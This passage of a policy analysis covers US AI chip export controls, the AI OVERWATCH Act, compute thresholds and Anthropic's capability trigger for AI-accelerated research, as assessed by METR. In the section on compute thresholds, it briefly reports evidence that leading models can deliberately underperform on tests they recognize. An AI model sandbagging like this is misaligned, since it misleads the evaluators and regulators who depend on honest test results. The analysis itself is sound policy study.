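Foreign governments face similar uncertainty. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the controls. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their standing in the US export control system. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's rare-earth controls helped win the stay of the Affiliates Rule in 2025, which gives it good reason to try such measures again.

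Defenders of the present system can argue that this flexibility is useful. The United States needed rare earths, and it could bargain for them because officials could suspend a control within days. A statute that fixed chip limits, as some members of Congress now propose, would have made that exchange much harder. But if officials are willing to trade a control away, the other side has a reason to create problems that only a concession will solve. It is also hard to ask allies to give up sales because of a security risk and then set that risk aside in exchange for rare earths.

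BIS can justify acting without notice much more easily when it tightens a control than when it loosens one, because companies can undermine a restriction, but not a relaxation, by stockpiling in advance. Officials could therefore have given notice of the H20 reversal, the H200 rule and the extension of the stay without weakening any control. Even with sudden restrictions, much of the harm comes from the lack of any stated condition for the next change. A company can plan around a chip limit that will rise when a published measurement reaches a set value, but not around the outcome of a summit. BIS already puts end dates on its temporary licenses and stays, and it could put a review date on the 12,000,000 threshold when it answers the comments due in January 2027.

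## Writing chip thresholds into statute: the AI OVERWATCH Act and the satellite precedent

After BIS banned the H20, allowed it again and then opened the way for the stronger H200, members of Congress sought to take some of these decisions away from the agency. Their main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would write chip thresholds into ECRA and let BIS change them only after a long wait and under strict conditions. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense act.

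The AI OVERWATCH Act had no expiry date when introduced. The version for the defense act reportedly bans sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress imposed similar restrictions on commercial satellites in 1998, without an expiry date, and took 14 years to reverse them.

### How the bill works

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April 2026. It divides data center chips into two groups.

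*Covered* chips have a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP combined with fast memory or high computing power for their size. Selling one to a company based in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia would require a license. At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and certify, among other things, that the sale would not harm national security.

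*Restricted* chips are those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same threshold as in the H200 rule, and any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reaches the lower limit of 4,800. BIS would have to refuse every license for these chips, and the president could not make exceptions. According to Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, the date is meant to stop companies from designing new chips to fall just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

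The bill would then work in stages:

1. On the day it becomes law, all existing licenses to sell covered chips to these countries end.
2. BIS refuses every new application within one business day. This continues until 14 days after the commerce secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. BIS may then approve licenses for covered chips, after 30 days' notice to Congress. The first approval can therefore come no sooner than about 44 days after the strategy.
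4. From 24 months after the strategy, BIS may change the thresholds for both groups. It must find that the change has "no adverse impact" on national security. The commerce secretary must consult Congress and send it an updated strategy at least 30 days ahead, and an interagency committee must approve the change by majority vote.

The text sets no deadline for the strategy, although both the total ban and the 24-month freeze depend on it. Officials who opposed all sales could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, and prevent the thresholds from ever changing, by never submitting one. This default is the reverse of a sunset clause, because sales stay banned until an official acts.

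The conditions for later changes also favor tightening. A tighter limit passes the test easily, but almost any relaxation has some adverse effect on security, and the test doesn't let BIS weigh that effect against a benefit. BIS may not have to wait to tighten, because the bill covers any chip classified under entry 3A090 and doesn't specify which date's version of the entry applies. BIS could apparently bring more chips under the law by rewriting the entry, but it could not release any that meet the statutory numbers. Like Helms–Burton, the bill sets a minimum level of restriction and no maximum.

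### The questions the strategy must answer

The strategy is the closest thing to a review in the bill. It must include an estimate of how many AI chips China can make, a comparison with American and allied production, and a judgment on whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips. It must also include an analysis, with numbers where possible, of the AI that China could build using only its own chips and equipment.

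These are good questions that bear directly on *C*, the date when Chinese firms can make enough good chips of their own, but none concerns *T*, the date when very powerful AI arrives. The strategy must include a plan to "win the artificial intelligence race", but Congress would not learn from it when officials expect the race to be decided, or what would persuade them that their date was wrong.

A U.S. House of Representatives version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adds a yearly Pentagon report on how China's military uses AI. The report would be useful evidence about one purpose of the controls, but it too leaves out when powerful AI might arrive.

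### The GAIN AI Act's updating clause

The GAIN AI Act, a predecessor to OVERWATCH with a simpler update schedule, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its fiscal 2026 defense bill, but Khawam reports that negotiators dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The table compares OVERWATCH's updating clause with the one in the House version of GAIN, as summarized in Legisletter's *H.R. 5885*.

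| | AI OVERWATCH Act (April 2026) | GAIN AI Act (House version) |
|---|---|---|
| First possible update | 24 months after a strategy that has no deadline | 24 months after the law takes effect |
| What BIS may do | Add or modify limits | Add limits |
| Main check on BIS | Security finding, consultation with Congress, committee vote | Public comments on a proposed rule |

Companies could have known GAIN's starting date in advance, but the clause appears to let BIS only tighten controls. OVERWATCH also allows controls to be relaxed, in principle. A clause that combined GAIN's fixed starting date with OVERWATCH's power to tighten or relax controls would be better than either.

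Critics attacked GAIN mainly on commercial grounds. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, argues that GAIN would restrict even weak chips built to comply with earlier controls. Howell also warns of "designing out", in which foreign companies avoid US controls by developing products without any American technology. The same objection applies to OVERWATCH's TPP limit of 4,800 for new chips, which is very low by current standards. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000.

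### What the frozen numbers would cover

If the April text became law at the end of December 2026 and the strategy reached Congress three months later, the thresholds could not change until the end of March 2029.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, performs about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when training models, which gives a TPP of about 140,000. The H100 of 2022 had a TPP of about 15,800. The leading chip's TPP has grown nearly ninefold in four years, or about threefold every two years. If that pace continued, the leading chip at the end of the freeze would have a TPP of about 420,000. The figure may well be lower, because part of the past growth came from joining two large chips in one package and from counting less precise arithmetic.

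| Chip | TPP | Share of leading chip's TPP, spring 2027 | Share, spring 2029 (projected) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2% | under 1% | License, notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 11% | 4% | License, notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 15% | 5% | License, notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 26% | 9% | Banned |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 100% | 33% | Banned |
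| A new data center chip of 2028 | 5,000 | | 1% | Banned |

The H20 falls below the computing limits, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, well above the bill's separate limit of 1,400.

As with the supercomputer limits, the control would become tighter relative to the market by default. It would not reach office machines, because the bill excludes ordinary processors and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. But within data centers, the odd result in the table's last row would become normal. In 2028, BIS could license an H200 but would have to refuse a new chip with a third of its power. As manufacturers stop making the older models, the range of chips BIS can license would narrow to products like the H20, with weak processors and fast memory, and case-by-case review would become a near-total ban.

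The limit of 4,800 for new chips is also below what Chinese companies can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C, on sale in 2025, has a TPP of roughly 12,000. By the test Goodman and colleagues applied to supercomputers, the limit is too low because it blocks sales of something the buyer already has.

That test fits AI chips poorly, though, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and China's main problem is quantity. Khawam notes that the January rule on H200 sales would have let Chinese companies buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. A ban on chips no better than Huawei's can still hold back Chinese AI if Huawei can't make enough of them. The ban stops working when Chinese production catches up, but the April text would not let BIS respond until the freeze had ended.

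### The defense bill and the 18 months

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, announced that OVERWATCH would be part of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. The announcement describes a ban on the most advanced chips "for 18 months", a time limit that the April text lacks.

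A week after the November elections, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive had made chip legislation more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach OVERWATCH and two related bills to the defense act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the length of the ban as "at least 18 months". Blackwell is the chip generation that includes the B200.

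GAIN is not among the three bills. Senator Jim Banks's office regards GAIN's main principles as already part of the H200 rule and presents OVERWATCH as codifying that rule. That description of OVERWATCH is only partly accurate for the April text, which cancels licenses granted under the rule and bans new chips that the rule would let BIS consider.

If the defense act becomes law at the end of December, the 18 months would run to the end of June 2028. Only the limit on BIS's discretion would then expire. BIS would still control the chips under its ordinary powers and could go on refusing licenses, so the end of the ban would not open the Chinese market. This makes the clause much safer than the expiry date in the old Export Administration Act, since a missed deadline would not leave sensitive goods uncontrolled. The clause would also put less pressure on Congress to decide, because supporters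 of the controls would not need to win a vote to keep them.

If AGI arrives in roughly 2028 to 2029, as Hassabis expects, Congress would hand the decision back to BIS on that date just as a lead in chips became most valuable. Someone who agreed with the expert panel's median of 2050 would worry instead that Congress will renew the ban many times without reconsidering its purpose.

### The satellite precedent

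By 1996 the executive branch had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible system. In February of that year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American engineers helped investigate, and officials later concluded that the engineers' advice could have improved China's missiles. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 1999 by putting commercial satellites and their parts back on the munitions list, and the president could no longer remove them, even if the risk had passed.

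The restriction applied to sales everywhere, so a satellite for a close ally needed the same kind of license as a weapon. A European manufacturer designed out the controlled American parts and began advertising satellites without them. Some of these satellites flew on Chinese rockets. According to the US satellite industry's trade association, the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent in the mid-2000s.

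Satellite makers blamed the law for much of this, but the telecommunications crash at the start of the 2000s also cut commercial orders, and European manufacturers had been catching up before Congress acted. Market shares also move sharply from year to year because a few expensive satellites make up much of the revenue. The timing and the European advertising suggest that the law did real damage, but we can't measure how much by simply comparing market shares before and after it.

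In 2009 Congress ordered the Defense and State departments to assess the risk of removing satellites from the munitions list. Their report of April 2012 found that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's export controls without harming national security. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2013 restored the president's power to move them but kept the ban on exports to China. New rules took effect in 2014, more than 15 years after the original law.

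OVERWATCH avoids the satellite law's most damaging feature because its bans apply only to countries of concern. It would also exempt approved American cloud companies from some license requirements when they install their own chips elsewhere. Chipmakers would lose Chinese customers but would not face new obstacles in allied markets. However, the April text shares the satellite law's other weakness, since officials could not quickly lift the restriction if they came to think it was mistaken.

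### Protecting a control, including a mistaken one

The case for a statute rests on the H20 reversal. If Congress had set the threshold in law, the president could not have given way during the trade talks, so China would have had less reason to press him. Allies and companies could also have relied on the limit.

Khawam counters that lawmakers design a ban for one threat and one political moment, and that inertia can keep it in place after the reasons for it have weakened. He notes that the 24-month freeze would last for most of Trump's second term. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the freeze would outlast the term unless officials submitted the strategy within about a month. This suggests that the sponsors chose the period to restrain a particular president, whatever they expected of AI.

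Khawam would prefer to treat the most powerful chips like major arms sales, which the president must report to Congress in advance. Congress can then stop a sale by joint resolution, a power that the House version of OVERWATCH includes for covered chips. But the president can veto the resolution, and of the about 300 that members have introduced against arms sales since the 1970s, none has blocked a sale. Congress influences sales mostly through informal talks, in which the State Department usually holds back a sale that a senior committee member opposes. Khawam acknowledges that this requires a cooperative administration, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored such an objection to $8 billion in arms for Israel. Notice alone would probably not have stopped the H200 policy, so members who want to prevent such sales have good reason to insist on a ban.

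David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, made a different objection. Like Lutnick, he favored selling chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and he thought that refusing to sell helps Huawei. Whether a statute would lock in a mistake or prevent one depends on whether he is right. Congress can't settle that by choosing a threshold, but evidence on Chinese chip production would help, and the strategy is supposed to collect it. But the April text calls for this evidence at the start and then stops BIS from acting on it for two years.

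An 18-month limit reduces the harm a mistaken ban can do, provided that Congress doesn't extend it automatically. Renewal may be easy, because Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there. If a ban costs American companies little in its first years, few of them have a reason to lobby against it. Jackson–Vanik survived for a similar reason, since importers were paying normal tariffs anyway.

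## Triggers tied to AI capability: compute thresholds and developers' commitments

The AI OVERWATCH Act sets limits on chips, regardless of what people build with them. Other rules set limits on AI models, which are closer to the subject of forecasts about very powerful AI. Some of these rules use *training compute*, the number of operations a developer performs to train a model, as a proxy for its capabilities, while others name the capability itself. Most capability triggers are in safety policies that AI companies have written for themselves, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of these triggers.

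### Legal thresholds on training compute

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

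The Commission can also change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within about three months. The law requires the Commission to do so when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary, but sets no timetable. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas a power with a sunset clause would lapse unless renewed.

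California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the governor before the law passed, advised lawmakers to allow for changes to both the values of thresholds and the metrics behind them. SB 53 does this through an annual review. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still fit and recommend changes, which only the legislature can adopt.

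The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a threshold that could change without anyone deciding to change it. Its entry 4E091 controlled the *weights* (the trained numbers that make a model work) of closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Perkins Coie explains that the entry covered closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials were to deny licenses by default to companies based outside the United States and 18 allies. The entry exempted *open* models, whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model trained on fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open one.

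If *M* is the number of operations needed to match the best open model, the threshold was in effect the larger of 10²⁶ and *M*. This is close to the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues used for supercomputers, since there is little point in guarding something weaker than what anyone can already get. A Chinese company could have freed some American models from the control by publishing a strong model of its own, but by then the American weights would have been worth much less to a thief.

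*M* is hard to measure. Officials would have had to decide which tests show that two models are equally good and estimate the cheapest way to train one. *M* also falls when training methods improve, even if no new open model appears.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, extends the control to foreign models trained on US-controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions. BIS dropped enforcement before companies had to comply, so nobody has seen the adjustment work in practice.

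| Rule | Threshold (operations) | How it changes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission decides, Parliament or Council can block | Stays fixed |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Department recommends every year, legislature decides | Stays fixed |
| Entry 4E091 | 10²⁶, or *M* if higher | Follows the best open model | Can rise |

### Why training compute is losing value

According to Perkins Coie, 10²⁶ operations was about double what developers had used to train the most advanced models of January 2025. Under the ageing formula for the supercomputer limits, a threshold set at twice the current level lasts one doubling period, which is less than eight months if training compute triples every year. The EU threshold was already only about a fifth of the compute used to train the largest models.

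A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year. But the models trained just below it also become more capable each year, because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes capability as depending on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods.

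Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If efficiency kept growing at that rate for two years, a model trained on 10²⁶ operations at the end would be as capable as one trained on 9 × 10²⁶ at the start.

The same document explains that doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. A developer could then match a 10²⁶-operation model from the year before with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds. Training compute would thus be least informative about models' capabilities during a sudden acceleration, when a government would most need that information.

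Some gains also come from how developers use a model after its main training. Epoch AI, a research group, found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently when *reasoning models* arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. They can improve their answers by computing for longer each time someone uses them, but a threshold on training compute does not count those operations.

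Compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas capability tests come afterwards. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, also cites evidence that leading models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favor compute, which makes it a reasonable way to decide which developers must submit to closer examination, though it is a poor test of whether very powerful AI has arrived.

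### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes the alternative. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would first have to make the model hard to steal and hard to trick into helping.

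Commitments triggered by a capability rather than a forecast date appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can accept the same commitment, because its expensive requirements take effect only when the capability appears.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, and GovAI names SB 53 and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on such frameworks.

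The condition that triggers a commitment has proved hard to specify. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and the best ones kept changing. The company would instead have to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. This is probably a better way to judge a particular model, but it makes the trigger less predictable to outsiders, who no longer know beforehand which measurement will set it off.

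Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) weakened what the company promised to do once a capability threshold was reached. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a serious argument that applies to any company's promise to stop, and it also supports a threshold that binds every developer. Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant companies.

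### A threshold that kept changing

One of Anthropic's thresholds bears directly on when very powerful AI might arrive. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could lead to better AI, faster research and so on. Its wording has changed repeatedly:

| Version | What counts as meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
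| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Revised definition, which Anthropic called mostly a clarification |
| July 2026 | Full substitution for the company's researchers, or "dramatic acceleration" |

Under the July wording, full substitution means that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Dramatic acceleration has several conditions:

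1. Anthropic observes *or expects* AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
2. The normal rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
4. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

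The July revision also settled whether the threshold would be met if progress stayed constant only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere, a question that had come up inside Anthropic. It would not, even though research would be much faster than it would have been without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The choice is sensible for that purpose, but it made the threshold harder to meet a month before Anthropic reported on whether it had met it.

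Anthropic's policy links meeting the threshold to plans for stronger security, complete logging of AI development and more testing. The firmest consequence is outside review of risk reports that have significant redactions. Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop developing AI, and the company commits to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

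### Measuring the acceleration

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

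Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized its public claim that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

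The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the line. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe and added that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

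METR published its own estimate the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce it. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

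The main measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

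Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is natural, but METR's central figures don't quite establish it. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. Actual progress was only about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18), and the policy requires a doubling against both the historical rate and the rate expected without AI. The 80 percent is a guess, so this arithmetic doesn't settle the question either, but it shows that two careful readers could accept every number and still disagree about whether the condition had been met.

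Other measures give very different figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, though some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' effective labor, because experiments also need computing power and good ideas get harder to find. A trigger set at "twice as fast" could therefore have fired long ago or not at all, depending on whether its drafter meant code output, researchers' productivity or progress in capabilities.

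### Anthropic's announcement and Google's report

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's reports, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

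Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress the month before, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the unusually strong results of one new model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

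Both companies could be right about themselves, since they may use AI differently and they measured progress on different internal scales. METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The fastest company probably matters most to a government that wants to know when very powerful AI will arrive. To estimate how long a national lead will last, a government needs comparable figures from several companies, including Chinese ones, and nobody has those figures.

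The announcement should matter for chip policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's findings moved many people toward shorter timelines, and Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation would produce superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each acceleration causes more acceleration without reaching a bottleneck, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured doubling. Still, the announcement was the closest thing yet to a public measurement of whether the forecast behind the controls was coming true early. No US export control refers to it, so none changed automatically.

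### Who measures, and what the public sees

METR could make its estimate because Anthropic gave it access, on terms that have varied between reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that there had been redactions.

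METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is hard to dismiss, since a government that restricts chips to preserve a lead would hardly want to publish the methods behind it. But if the evidence stays secret, Congress, chipmakers and foreign governments would have to trust a finding they could not check, much as legislators had to vote on Section 702 without the court opinion they had asked for.

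A government could require companies to give officials the evidence in confidence. It could then publish the estimate, its margin of error and a description of what it had withheld. METR's assessment shows that this much is possible. Publishing only whether a company has crossed the threshold would repeat the problem of the August report.

It is becoming difficult for anyone to measure how much AI speeds up work. The cleanest method is to give people similar tasks and randomly allow or forbid AI on each one. METR (2026) found that such trials had become unreliable because some software developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The remaining evidence is mostly internal data, which the companies control.

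Companies also have reasons to prefer a high or low estimate, depending on what the trigger does. A developer that must slow down or spend more on security when it crosses a threshold benefits from a low estimate. If a government also used the estimate to decide whether to tighten controls on chip exports to the developer's Chinese competitors, the developer would benefit from a high one. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter export controls, so it would have both incentives. A government that used Anthropic's figures for export policy would need someone else to verify them, even if the company were honest.

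The law would also have to specify how much certainty the trigger requires. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2, so the data alone could not show whether the threshold had been passed. If the interval kept the same proportions, a trigger that required the whole interval to lie above 2 would fire only at an estimate of about 2.5, while one that required any part of it to lie above 2 would fire at about 1.4. The difference between those two estimates is larger than the difference between METR's estimate and the threshold.

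### Whether an expectation should count

Anthropic's threshold lets the company act before the doubling is complete, which is useful because safeguards take time to build. Chip controls also take time to have an effect, so a government that waits for a capability to appear may act too late.

A trigger based on expected progress still depends on a forecast. Karnofsky's scheme was appealing because people with different timelines could agree on it, but they will not agree on what a company expects. It is also hard to show that an expectation was wrong unless the company gives a date by which it should come true. A government that wanted early warning could adopt a temporary measure based on an expectation and require an observed result before extending it.

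### Who may rewrite the threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to guard its mission. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. SB 53 also legally requires large developers to publish and justify major changes to their safety frameworks, but it leaves them free to make the changes.

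A developer can revise its thresholds often and still be acting in good faith. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the February wording was vague because it depended on what a model *could* do to the pace of progress in an earlier period. Keeping that wording for consistency would have made later measurements less useful. In 2024 the company also changed an earlier threshold, for models able to copy themselves and adapt without help, into a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation. It had decided that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need the stronger safeguards.

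Bommasani and colleagues are right that thresholds need some way to change, but it is dangerous to let the party bound by a trigger change it during a measurement. Anthropic's August report was the first to apply the July definition, which had taken effect only weeks earlier. A government could let its agency revise a threshold after public comment but require that the new wording apply only to later measurements. BIS would need this limit as much as a company does, because it can rewrite a technical definition within days and officials may dislike the result under the old one.

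### What happens when progress is slow

If AI progress stalled, the European and Californian thresholds would stay where they were. Developers of large models would keep their duties, and fewer new models might exceed the thresholds. The Commission could raise its threshold, but the law provides for this as a response to advances in technology. California's yearly review could recommend a change for any reason, though the legislature would still have to pass it.

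Anthropic's threshold would remain unmet. Once the company has declared the threshold met, the policy describes no procedure for declaring that the acceleration has ended. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay development lapses if the company stops believing it has a significant lead, but that depends on competitors catching up, regardless of the overall pace of AI progress.

Entry 4E091 came closest to a rule that would loosen if AI progress slowed. If the best closed models had stopped improving, open ones would probably have caught up, and the exemption would have released more closed models from control. The number released would have depended on how BIS estimated *M*. Only the controls on weights would have loosened, because the chip limits in the same rule had no such exemption.

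Mehta proposes that safeguards inside AI companies tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods, as banks must hold more capital during a credit boom. A public index would track the rate of progress over recent weeks or, at most, a few quarters. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it. A dangerous result on a test chosen in advance could tighten the rules at once, even if the index had not moved.

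The analogy with banking is imperfect because some of the risk goes away when a credit boom ends, but a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after progress slows. Rules that guard against an existing capability should therefore stay in place during a stall. But each year without very powerful AI weakens the case for chip controls that rest on a short timeline.

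## Data centers and industrial policy justified by an AI race

BIS can loosen a chip control by publishing a rule, but data centers and their contracts will remain even if very powerful AI arrives much later than officials expect. By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centers, equipment and energy, and some of their leases run for 30 years. Most of this money is private, but the US government helps with land, faster permits, tax breaks, loans and share purchases. Officials often justify this help by citing a race with China.

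### What companies have committed

Big Tech has committed $1.3 trillion to leases that have not begun and $1.9 trillion to other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total slightly overstates AI spending because it includes items such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

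These promises are in addition to the companies' current spending. The 2026 figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), and the lease figures come from Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Leases signed but not begun, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $137 billion |
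| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | $85 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | $329 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | $279 billion, plus $68 billion signed in July |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | not counted |
| Oracle | not counted | $260 billion |

The capital spending adds up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all of those five companies except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

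A company records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building. Until then, the payments appear only in the notes to its accounts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares this to a household that has agreed to rent a vacation house for the next five summers, which a bank would not treat like a mortgage. The sums are also less of a burden than they look, because the companies will pay them over many years. If Oracle paid its $260 billion evenly over 17 years, the payments would be worth about $160 billion on the day they began, assuming a 6 percent interest rate.

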